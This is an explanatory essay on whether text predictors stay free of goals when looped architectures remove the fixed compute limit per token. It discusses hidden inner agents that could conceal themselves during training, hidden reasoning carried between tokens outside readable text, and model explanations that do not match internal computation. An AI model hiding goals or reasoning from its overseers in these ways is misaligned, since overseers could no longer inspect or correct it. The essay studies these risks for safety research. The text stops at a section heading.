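# Does next-token training keep a predictor free of goals when its compute is unlimited?

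## What does it mean to call a predictor goal-agnostic, and what arguments support it?

A predictor is goal-agnostic if it has no unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world. Some writers on AI safety think that a language model trained only to predict text is goal-agnostic. A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An ordinary model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, because the text passes through its stack of layers only once. Part of the case for goal agnosticism rests on how little the model can work out in that single pass. This part is weaker for a model that is also trained only on prediction but applies the same block of layers to its internal state up to a thousand times before producing each token. The rest of the case rests on the training,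 and it is unclear how much support the training provides by itself.

Goal agnosticism matters because almost any goal about the world gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and to acquire power, since both help with nearly everything else. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a long line of theoretical work for this claim. A system with no such goal would lack that reason. The term "goal agnostic" comes from porby, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems* (2023), porby argues that an idealised predictor places no value on whether anyone presses its shutdown button, so it has no motive to guard the button. It also has no motive to disguise its internal workings from researchers who inspect them.

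### What next-token loss measures

Next-token loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the model has read "She opened" in a training text that continues "the door slowly". It gives "the" a probability of 0.5, then "door" 0.4 after reading "the", and "slowly" 0.05 after reading "door". With natural logarithms, the three penalties are 0.69, 0.92 and 3.00, so the average is about 1.54, most of it from "slowly". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that lower this average over a very large body of text.

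The loss usually can't reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If a sentence about a fair coin ends in "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 has an average loss of about 1.20. The true probabilities give the lowest average loss, and no amount of computation can reduce it below 0.69.

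The scoring formula uses only the model's probabilities and text that someone has already written, so it doesn't include what happens in the world after a prediction. While the model trains on a fixed body of text, its predictions can't change that text, so it can't improve its score by making a prediction come true.

### The model and the agents it simulates

A predictor of human writing has to predict people who want things. It will assign high probability to strong moves when given the record of a game between two strong chess players, and to moves that give pieces away when the game is antichess, which a player wins by losing all their pieces. We can usefully describe the players in both records as having preferences about the board. That doesn't show that the model has those preferences, since the same weights predict the moves in both games. Each player is a simulated agent, or simulacrum,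 meaning a character or process whose behaviour the model predicts.

The difference shows most clearly in instrumental behaviour, which means doing something because it helps bring about a later outcome. A chess player who gives up a knight to win a queen four moves later is behaving instrumentally, but a model that merely predicts the sacrifice is not. The model would be behaving instrumentally if, for instance, it raised the probability of a forced line of play because the later moves would then be easier to predict. In *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby argues that instrumental behaviour by the model is what makes it seem like an agent, and that predictors show little of it because training grades each output immediately, with no external steps in between. By contrast, a game-playing system that earns its reward after thousands of moves has to learn a policy made up almost entirely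 of intermediate steps.

A third possibility is an inner agent, a goal-directed process inside the trained network whose goal is not the training objective. The idea goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. An inner agent in a chess predictor would predict moves well during training because doing so served some other goal, and it might stop once good prediction no longer served that goal. A network that searches internally does not necessarily contain an inner agent, since it could learn to look several moves ahead simply because that improves its forecast of a grandmaster's reply. porby expects predictors to learn such procedures, particularly when their computing time is unlimited, but doubts that the procedures would acquire goals of their own.

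### porby's definition and its two conditions

The fullest statement is porby's *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023), which sets two conditions.

The first condition is that a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible probability of producing a dangerously capable optimiser with incorrigible preferences about the outside world. "Incorrigible" here means that the optimiser would resist correction. porby's standard for "negligible" is closer to the chance of guessing a block of text from its SHA-256 hash than to 0.1%. The hash is a short fingerprint that reveals practically nothing about the original text.

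The second condition is that it must be wrong to describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. porby borrows von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard model of a rational agent, in which an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximised a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. The utility function that best describes a goal-agnostic system gives positive value only to the mapping from input to output, which for a predictor means giving certain probabilities for a given text. The system has complete control over its own output, so it can satisfy such "values" immediately, without acting on the outside world.

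A goal-agnostic predictor can have conditional preferences but not unconditional ones. The chess predictor favours winning moves only when the record is of a chess game, and it has no preference about boards when the game changes. But a predictor trained with the same loss function to reproduce one particular person in every circumstance would show that person's preferences in every context, and porby accepts that it would not be goal-agnostic. So even on porby's account, next-token loss is not sufficient, and the training data must also be broad. One can write a purely conditional utility function for any agent, humans included, by listing what it does in each situation, so the existence of such a function does not show that an agent is goal-agnostic. The test is whether a description in terms of unconditional preferences fails.

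porby separates the two conditions with a deliberately bad machine. InertBot does nothing. DevilBot tries to output whatever leads to the worst possible outcomes. Wire the two together with a switch, so that InertBot runs when the switch points left and DevilBot when it points right. The combined machine meets the second condition, because turning it on does not by itself start an agent with designs on the world. It plainly fails the first, since a blind flip of the switch gets DevilBot half the time. A large language model, on porby's account, is a machine of the same general type with a vastly bigger switch. The text in front of the model sets the switch, and porby pictures 10^500 positions, only one of which is DevilBot. That number is an illustration and nobody has measured it. The claim it illustrates is that a model of very varied text has so many ways to behave that a dangerous one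 almost never comes up unless somebody looks for it.

Goal agnosticism is a weaker property than safety, partly because people do look for DevilBot on purpose, and the definition doesn't require any minimum effort to find it. porby concedes that a system could satisfy the definition and still be extremely fragile and dangerous to use. If someone conditions a strong predictor to continue a catastrophic plan, it will do so, and the instructions will be as harmful as if a system that wanted the catastrophe had written them. porby calls misuse an extreme concern and would treat the core capabilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons. In a reply below the post, porby put the overall probability of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75 to 80% of that to misuse.

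Goal agnosticism also doesn't rule out accidents. One commenter on the *FAQ* described a system that invents something powerful and releases it without checking the consequences, because it has no wants that would give it a reason to check. Nobody, including the system, would have endorsed the result. porby agreed that this could happen and classed it as accidental misuse by humans, who would have failed to narrow the predictor into something more careful. That answer keeps the definition intact, but it makes the people who use the model responsible for much of the safety work.

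### Two kinds of argument

Arguments that a real predictor is goal-agnostic are compute-based, objective-based or both. In a compute-based argument, the predictor lacks goals because it can't do enough computation per token to have or pursue them. In an objective-based argument, it lacks goals because next-token loss penalises acting on them, or never rewards it.

| Argument | Appeals to | What it would have to show |
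|---|---|---|
| Constant time: a single pass is too short for scheming | Compute | Pursuing a hidden goal takes more serial steps than one token allows |
| Pruning: training trims whatever does not help prediction | Both | Spare capacity stays scarce |
| Immediate grading: no prediction earns credit for later events | Objective | Long internal computation does not breed goals that the grading misses |
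| Prediction bias: steering the text makes some prediction worse | Objective | Every useful act of steering raises the loss |
| Broad data: no single goal fits everything in the training text | Objective | The data are varied enough to make every learned goal conditional |
| Gradual growth: a half-formed inner agent would predict badly before it could hide | Both | No inner agent arrives already able to hide |

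Looping removes the first argument's premise and casts doubt on both mixed arguments. The pruning argument depends on a useless process taking up room that prediction could use. The gradual growth argument depends on a long period in which the model is too weak to recognise that it is in training, and extra computation per token could shorten that period.

porby saw the problem early. Asked in the *FAQ* whether predictive loss automatically gives robust goal agnosticism, porby answers no, and adds that most modern language models are restricted partly because there is little space between input and output. A thought experiment follows. Replace the network with a simulated world in which a hero receives a scroll of strange runes, spends several years on a quest, and comes back with a new scroll carrying 50,257 runes, which plays the part of the model's output. A whole world of sentient beings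 now sits between the question and the answer, with room for all kinds of goals. porby grants that a deceptive inner agent seems much more likely here than in an ordinary network. The example is extravagant, but it holds the objective fixed and varies only what happens inside, which is the comparison that a thousand-loop model calls for.

Porby makes the same concession in the other posts. *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* lists what would have to be true for a hidden agent to develop inside a predictor, and one condition is enough space for it to learn to act instrumentally beyond a single run of the model. In *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby guesses that worrying instrumental behaviour within one pass would appear only at a threshold well above what ordinary uses require. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* says that architectures without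 the time limits of GPT-like models are more likely to develop rich internal optimisation. These are informed hunches, and porby asks for experiments to test them, but they show that the position's leading advocate was relying on limited compute as well as on the loss.

Bengio and colleagues make a purer objective-based case. They want a predictor that forecasts agents and the effects of actions without choosing its forecasts to bring anything about, and they call such a predictor disinterested. Their main requirement is that training be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may depend on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions but never on what happened after someone deployed a prediction. They prove a bound on the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor, which is small if such predictors are rare among the candidates and training does not concentrate on them. Their reasoning does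 not depend on the predictor doing only a short computation per answer. Like porby, they exclude misuse from the guarantee.

However, the result does not transfer to the thousand-loop language model. The proposed system trains on statements labelled with who claimed what and when, so that the predictor treats a person's expressed desire as evidence about that person. The paper gives requirements for this labelling step but no finished algorithm. By contrast, it warns that ordinary next-token training may lead models to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. porby would reply that the drives belong to the simulated people, provided that the drives stay conditional on the text. Whether they do depends on what the network learned, and we can't tell that from the loss function.

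### Three senses of "unbounded compute"

Arguments about predictors with unlimited compute often run together three different suppositions.

(a) **Uncapped steps** means that the model has no fixed limit on serial steps per token, where a serial step is one that must wait for the result of the previous step. A looping model gets closer to this as it is allowed more loops, regardless of how well it has been trained.

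(b) **Uncapped steps and full training.** The model has no cap on its steps, and training has continued until the loss is as low as it can get. porby's idealised predictor belongs here because its probabilities contain no systematic error. The idealisation also requires training data that cover practically everything, which porby calls a strong assumption. Bengio and colleagues' target is partly similar, because extra compute brings their predictor closer to it while the dataset stays the same.

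(c) **The mathematical ideal** is a predictor that can run every program, which no one could build. The standard example is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

An argument can hold under one of these suppositions and fail under another. The constant-time argument already fails under (a). The prediction-bias argument is strongest under (b), which assumes that training has removed every error it could; a looping model only halfway through training may still have some of those errors. Even under (b), a perfect score on the training text constrains the model less on inputs unlike anything in that text. Arguments about how an inner agent would have to grow step by step don't apply under (c), because there are no weights and no training run.

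## What did a fixed amount of compute per token rule out?

A fixed amount of compute per token rules out any algorithm that needs more serial steps than the model's layers can perform. porby argues that no training data, fine-tuning or optimiser can make such an algorithm fit in the network. If pursuing a hidden goal takes more serial steps of reasoning than the layers can perform, the model can't pursue one within a single token, whatever its training rewarded.

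Parallel work doesn't count against the limit. A layer does its sums all at once, so adding eight numbers takes no more steps in sequence than adding two. A longer text doesn't raise the limit. When the model processes the 500th token, it can use the intermediate results it computed for the previous 499, but each layer can use only what the layer below produced. The longest chain of dependent steps still passes through the layers only once.

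### The formal version

Circuit complexity, a branch of computer science, makes the limit precise. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021), Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith compare depth to the running time of a program on an idealised, fully parallel computer. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at any input length. These circuits can use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and the number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input length.

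Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that an ordinary transformer can't solve anything outside TC0 in a single pass if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain the basic argument behind such results. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute one layer, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

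A model with a fixed number of layers can, for example, decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s. It can attend equally to every position, which averages the digits, and then check whether the average is above one half. This takes the same number of layers for ten digits as for ten thousand.

One task that probably doesn't fit starts with five labelled cups in a row and a long list of instructions, each of which puts the cups in a new order. The model has to give the final order. Li and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that researchers widely conjecture this problem to lie outside TC0. Nobody has proved this, and Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is even an open question whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows as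 a power of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal also list AI planning among the problems that a transformer can't solve perfectly, which makes the theorem relevant to the question of goals. But they note that the limit applies only to exact solutions, and only once the input is large enough. An inner agent might need only a passable plan of five or six steps in a familiar kind of situation, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

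The theorem still allows a model of fixed depth to track the cups through a very long text. Five cups can be arranged in 120 ways, and any two rearrangements combine into one, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every pair. If the model combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, the list halves in each round, and 20 rounds are enough for more than a million instructions. A model that used five layers for each round could therefore, in principle, handle that many with a hundred layers. A model of fixed depth must fail only when the list grows too long for its layers. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. In a large set of if-then rules, for example, each conclusion can trigger further rules, and nobody knows how to work out all the consequences in so few rounds.

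### What the limit did for goal agnosticism

The limit supported the case for goal-free predictors in three separate ways, and a model can lose one of them while keeping the others.

A fixed amount of compute per token kept long plans out of the network. An inner agent that hid during training would have to work out whether it was in training, which output would serve its own goal, what an honest predictor would output, and whether the difference was worth the risk. Several of these steps depend on earlier ones. The model would have to fit them into the same forward pass as the prediction itself, and repeat them for every token where the agent might act.

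**A fixed amount of compute per token left the model little spare room.** In the *FAQ*, porby expects training to trim anything irrelevant to prediction, because an ordinary language model could use the space for something else. With the story of the hero and the scroll of runes, porby concedes that this scarcity matters. A wizard in that simulated world might guess something about the nature of reality, and porby expects trouble if he does. Excess internal space, porby says, is like a reward that arrives too rarely, because both give training too little control over what develops inside the model.

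However, the story adds more time to compute and more room for machinery at once. porby also specifies that training can't modify every part of the simulated world. A looped transformer gets more time, but it reuses the same weights on every loop, and training can adjust all of them. Its steps are no longer scarce but its weights still are, and we can't tell from porby's example which kind of scarcity was removing the extra machinery. porby is optimistic that tightly constrained predictors will win out anyway, because they are probably easier to train and more efficient.

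**Fixed compute per token pushed long reasoning into the text.** A model that needs more steps than one pass allows can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. People can read what it wrote and stop it between tokens. This is useful for safety even if the model has goals, because a long plan would have to go through the text.

Each of these supports has gaps even in a transformer with no loops at all.

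### Lookup tables and duplicate routes

porby acknowledges that a network can run an algorithm in fewer steps by storing answers in large lookup tables, and that an infinitely wide network could approximate almost any function without many serial steps.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a modest version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They used the stand-in to form hypotheses about how Haiku reaches an answer, then tested them by strengthening or suppressing the corresponding concepts inside Haiku itself.

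Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes that run in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table to look up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95. The table and the parallel work replace part of the serial procedure of adding the ones column and carrying.

Memorising can't replace the depth needed for arbitrarily long reasoning. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a model of fixed depth would probably need its width to grow faster than any power of the input length to get beyond TC0, but depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input length is enough for several problems that probably lie outside TC0. In the cups example, memorising the answer to every possible list of ten rearrangements would take a table of about 6 × 10^20 entries. A wide model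 can still memorise quick answers to situations it has met many times, and scheming may not require more than that.

The same experiments bear on whether training removes mechanisms that prediction doesn't need. Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that the model gets there in two internal steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route. This suggests that capacity isn't so limited that training leaves only one mechanism for each job. It doesn't show that training keeps irrelevant mechanisms, because both routes help with prediction.

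### Writing tokens restores the serial steps

The theorem about TC0 covers a single pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal say it doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Such a model gets another full pass through its layers for each token it writes. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer, it makes 2,000 passes, and each can use the results of the one before.

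How much the chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input length n. Most of the results below come from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, and some assume a simplified form of attention.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | The five-cup problem, among others, but nothing that needs more than about n² steps |
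| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can solve |

In the proofs, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves a reading head along a tape of symbols. The transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so it writes a record of each step. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the past movements to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. Each lookup fits in one pass, and the written record lets the transformer carry out more steps in sequence than one pass allows.

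These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal caution in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Still, they narrow the compute-based argument to the claim that the model can't do long reasoning *between* tokens. A system with no limit on how much it writes can reason at any length, and the remaining protection is that someone can read the text.

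That protection is imperfect too. After Haiku had added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it to explain how. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but they had found it using a different method internally. The model had learned to do addition and to explain addition separately. For a sum that fits in one pass, the explanation can be unrelated to the calculation. The text is more informative when the task is too long for one pass, because the model then depends on what it writes. A looped model depends less on its text even for long tasks, because it can add serial steps without writing anything, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) sets out.

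### Planning a rhyme within one pass

The strongest evidence that some planning can happen between two tokens comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know when Haiku had chosen "rabbit". It could have written a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word.

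They found instead that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, including "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

They then tried to change the plan directly. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the point where the model plans. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, often rebuilding the whole line to fit it. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and boosted "green" at different positions in the carrot poem, but this affected the final word only at the line break.

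The team found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the plan. Their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present these cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is. Haiku had also been trained further to be an assistant, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the planning came from next-token training alone.

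People who write couplets often choose the rhyme first, so a model that does the same can predict the rest of the line better. Training can encourage this kind of preparation even though it grades each token separately. The model uses results it computed at the line break to predict later tokens, so an error on "like" or "rabbit" also adjusts how it computes those results. The experiment shows that a single pass is long enough for some planning. But a plan for a rhyme is not a goal about the world, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Haiku was planning to affect anything beyond the text. The plan in the poem spans only one short line.

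porby had doubts of this sort about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. It can't divide arbitrarily large integers in one pass, and yet it can write working code. porby's intuition was that modelling a capable agent inside a constant-time pass would take an impractically large constant. But porby admitted that the same intuition, in 2016, would have dismissed what language models went on to do.

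### A debate about search inside the network

In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, two LessWrong users, habryka and dxu, discussed whether goal-directed thinking could happen inside one pass. habryka began with something close to the constant-time argument, that most kinds of search repeat a step many times and a transformer doesn't seem to repeat anything in the relevant way before it outputs a token. habryka could easily imagine search spread over a whole written answer but found it hard to imagine within a single pass.

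dxu answered with AlphaZero, a system that learned to play chess and other board games. Its network suggests the next move in a single pass, but it trained by imitating the results of a search through 800 positions. dxu inferred that the pass must contain something we would recognise as looking ahead, although the objective mentions only the next move. More generally, dxu argued that every pass takes constant time, yet a large enough model could have enough "time" inside it for behaviour that resembles search. A model that learned to imitate the writing of a superintelligence would presumably need it.

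The AlphaZero example is suggestive, but dxu was inferring what the network does from how it was trained. A network can reproduce the results of a search without searching, by recognising patterns that usually lead to good moves, much as Haiku looks up the last digit of a sum. The rhyme experiment is better evidence because the researchers intervened on the plan and saw the output change.

habryka's more durable point was about training. habryka called language models "1-token reasoners", because training doesn't encourage them to output an unlikely token now in order to make later tokens easier. Suppose a model faces an addition too long for a single pass. It would do better over the whole text if it first wrote out some working, which would buy it extra serial steps. Next-token training won't teach it to do that unless people write out their working in similar places, because the working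 would be a bad prediction of what comes next. To get a "2-token reasoner", habryka would train the model on its own two-token outputs and score the pair together.

A commenter objected that a language model already defines a probability distribution over whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token given the tokens before it, so sampling one token at a time is the same as sampling from the distribution over texts. habryka agreed but said the claim was about which tendencies training encourages. The distinction matters because a model can learn an accurate distribution over texts without learning to choose a token for its later effects.

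By the end, neither dxu nor habryka was relying on the length of the forward pass alone. dxu accepted that something in training would have to encourage search, and habryka argued from the training objective that current training doesn't. habryka also thought that a single pass could fit every task a human can do, although it might have to be "a really really long forward pass". A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, can lengthen its pass by looping more.

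## How do recurrent models remove the fixed limit, and how far have they got?

A recurrent-depth model removes the fixed limit by reusing layers in a loop. Each loop lengthens its longest chain of dependent steps without adding stored layers. The idea predates large language models. Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (2016) let a network learn when to stop computing. Dehghani and colleagues (2018) applied one shared set of transformer weights repeatedly in the Universal Transformer, aiming to match the generality of a Turing machine.

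### One token's path through Huginn

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn stores only eight layers.

Two input layers run once and turn each token into a list of 5,280 numbers that also reflects the text before it. The model then fills a second list of the same length, its internal state, with random numbers. A block of four layers takes the input list and the current state and produces a new state. The model applies this block repeatedly, and each application is one loop. After the last loop, two output layers convert the state into a probability for every possible next token. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

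The block receives the input list again on every loop, so the state doesn't have to preserve the whole question. Starting from a random state encourages the model to reach the same final state wherever it begins.

Geiping and colleagues trained the model with ordinary next-token loss, except that they drew the number of loops at random for each training text and scored only the prediction after the last loop. The average was 32 loops (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*), and a few texts got many more. The model therefore learned to give usable predictions over a wide range of loop counts. The loss did not penalize extra loops.

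Training normally adjusts the weights by tracing the error backwards through every step of the computation. Tracing it through a hundred loops would take a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues traced it through only the last eight. The input layers were still trained, because their output enters every loop.

In *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, Arike (2025) argues that this cut-off makes complex hidden planning less likely. If the error signal never reaches the first loop, training can't encourage the model to set up a plan there that helps 30 loops later. All the loops share the same weights, so a correction worked out for loop 30 also changes loop 1, but it gives loop 1 no credit for preparing anything more than eight loops ahead. Eight loops are still 32 layers' worth of steps, which leaves room for a plan of modest length. Arike also suspects that the cut-off was a way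 to save money, and that developers could extend it in later training.

The loops clearly help. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, Huginn solved none with one loop. With 32 loops it solved 34.8% or 42.1%, depending on how strictly one marks the format of the answer. Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on 180 billion tokens. It solved about 2% of the problems, while Huginn at the same point in training solved 9 to 10%. But Huginn used more computation, close to that of an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

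Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, Huginn hardly improved on hard tasks when it ran a single loop, but its 32-loop score on GSM8K roughly quadrupled. Almost all its progress on hard problems in that period therefore depended on repeating the block. But the benefit of adding loops levels off. Going from 16 loops to 32 changed its score by less than two points on each of eight standard benchmarks.

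### When the model stops and which predictions training scores

Huginn doesn't learn when to stop looping. Its users can either choose a number of loops or apply a rule that stops once two successive loops give almost the same next-token probabilities. Under that rule, Huginn took on average 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro, a pair of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens with up to four loops. Each loop repeats the model's whole stack of layers. After each one, a small learned component called the exit gate uses the model's internal state to compute the probability of stopping there.

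Suppose the gate gives stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops. The chance of stopping after the first loop is 0.2. The chance of continuing and then stopping after the second is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance of stopping after the third is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the fourth. In use, the model adds up these chances and stops when the total passes a threshold set by the user. With a threshold of 0.5, it would stop after two loops, where the total reaches 0.6. The gate's output depends on the model's internal state, so anything that shapes that state can also affect how long the model computes.

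The same four numbers help determine the training loss. Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and training scores each one, weighted by the chance of stopping at that loop. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5 after the four loops, the prediction part of its loss is about 1.29. Huginn's method would score only the final 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. So in Ouro, a process that made the early predictions worse would raise the loss even if it didn't change the last one.

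The gate could weaken that penalty by giving the early loops almost no weight. Zhu and colleagues found that plain next-token loss pushes it to do this. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight, they receive more training, and they get better still. To prevent this, the team added a term that rewards the gate for spreading its probability over all four loops. The term doesn't reward fewer loops over more, so it isn't a halting cost.

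A separate stage of training then teaches the gate to save computation. Zhu and colleagues freeze the rest of the model and train the gate on how much each extra loop lowers the loss. Its target probability of continuing is nearly 1 when another loop lowers the loss by 0.1, and about 0.44 when it brings no improvement. The pressure to stop is mild, and it can't remove anything from the frozen network. You, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* that other designs add a compute-budget penalty to the main loss. Such a penalty would also penalize any hidden process that needed extra loops.

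### Whether hidden work carries over to the next token

By default, Huginn starts each token from fresh random numbers. As in an ordinary transformer, a later token can use only results from an earlier point in the sequence of layers and loops. With 32 loops, the longest hidden chain is therefore 132 layers, however long the text is.

Geiping and colleagues also ran Huginn in a mode where the computation for each token starts from the previous token's final state. The hidden chain then continues from token to token without passing through the text, and could in principle last as long as the text. Huginn could work this way without being trained to, and it needed fewer loops on some questions. Arike finds this mode the most concerning part of the work, though he sees no sign that it improved the model's scores.

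A method for saving memory can have a similar effect. Huginn normally stores the results of each loop separately so that later tokens can look them up. Geiping and colleagues found that it did no worse on GSM8K when it stored results for only 16 loops and overwrote those of the first loop with those of the seventeenth. The next token's first loop then reads what earlier tokens computed in their seventeenth, so an engineer who only wanted to save memory would also lengthen the hidden chain.

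The looped coding model in *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) passes its state to the next token in a more limited way. Each loop after the first starts from the state that the previous loop produced for the previous token, so the model can compute loops for neighbouring tokens at the same time. But each move to the next token uses up one loop, so the chain of states can't grow beyond the number of loops.

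### How much a loop is worth

Looping costs about as much computation as adding new layers, so developers need a reason to loop instead of building a deeper ordinary model. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the exchange rate. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops and sent every token through 20 layers in all of them. The one-loop models had 20 different layers. The eight-loop models had two input layers, two output layers and a block of two layers that they ran eight times. They then fitted a single formula to the next-token loss on text the models hadn't seen:

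loss = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

N_rec is the number of parameters in the repeated block, N_once is the number outside it, r is the number of loops, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps compared with adding new blocks. If φ were 1, running a block four times would lower the loss as much as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the three extra runs would not lower it at all.

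Schwethelm and colleagues found a value of 0.46, which means that four loops make the repeated block count for about 1.9 times its actual parameters, and eight loops for about 2.6 times. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but it takes as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. The gap persisted when they trained a pair of models with about 20 times the computation of their largest earlier runs. A developer who wanted only the lowest next-token loss for a given amount of training computation would add distinct layers instead of loops.

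Tracing the error back through only the last few loops, as in Huginn's training, lowered the exponent to 0.38. That fits Arike's expectation that the cut-off limits what the loops learn to do together. The exponent also depends on the model's design, and it rose to 0.65 when the model had several parallel channels for passing information between loops.

Looping helps more on reasoning tasks than on average loss. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy kept rising, with diminishing returns. On simple reasoning tasks, extra loops had a slightly larger effect than extra layers. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a controlled comparison of larger models. Each looped model in the table stores 28 layers but sends every token through 112. MATH500 is a set of harder mathematics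 problems, and TriviaQA tests recall of facts.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shallow | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Whole stack looped, as in Ouro | 28 | 112 | 55.0 | 20.8 | 28.5 |
| Middle block looped, as in Huginn | 28 | 112 | 62.0 | 32.8 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary, deep | 112 | 112 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 38.8 |

Looping the middle block recovers nearly all of the advantage of a four-times-deeper model on GSM8K, but only a quarter of it on factual recall. In smaller controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter whether or not they looped, but that looped models were better at combining facts they already had. On these results, looping gives a model more computation but little extra capacity to store knowledge.

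Developers can also add loops to an already trained model. McLeish and colleagues did this with three open models of about a billion parameters. In TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, they kept the first four as input layers and the last four as output layers, turned layers 11 to 18 into a repeated block, and removed the rest. They gradually raised the average number of loops as training continued. With the same amount of further training compute, the looped versions did better on mathematics than the originals.

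Looping doesn't always help. You et al. added loops to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters and found that both Ouro's design and Huginn's did worse than the unlooped version for the same computation. With Ouro's design, a second loop made the prediction worse for 21.7% of tokens and hardly changed it for 52.3%. Some of those losses are unavoidable, since a better forecast can still give a lower probability to a surprising word. But most of the extra computation clearly went to tokens that didn't need it.

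Their own design, TaH2, trains a component to determine after each loop whether a token should continue. During training, when a token stops, the model runs one more loop to check whether that loop would have helped. On competition mathematics, TaH2 beat the unlooped model's best score by about 3.4 points at equal computation. Its advantage kept growing as the researchers raised the maximum from two loops to eight. With a maximum of eight, it used only 2.4 times as much computation per token as the unlooped model, so most tokens stopped early.

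### Running more loops than in training

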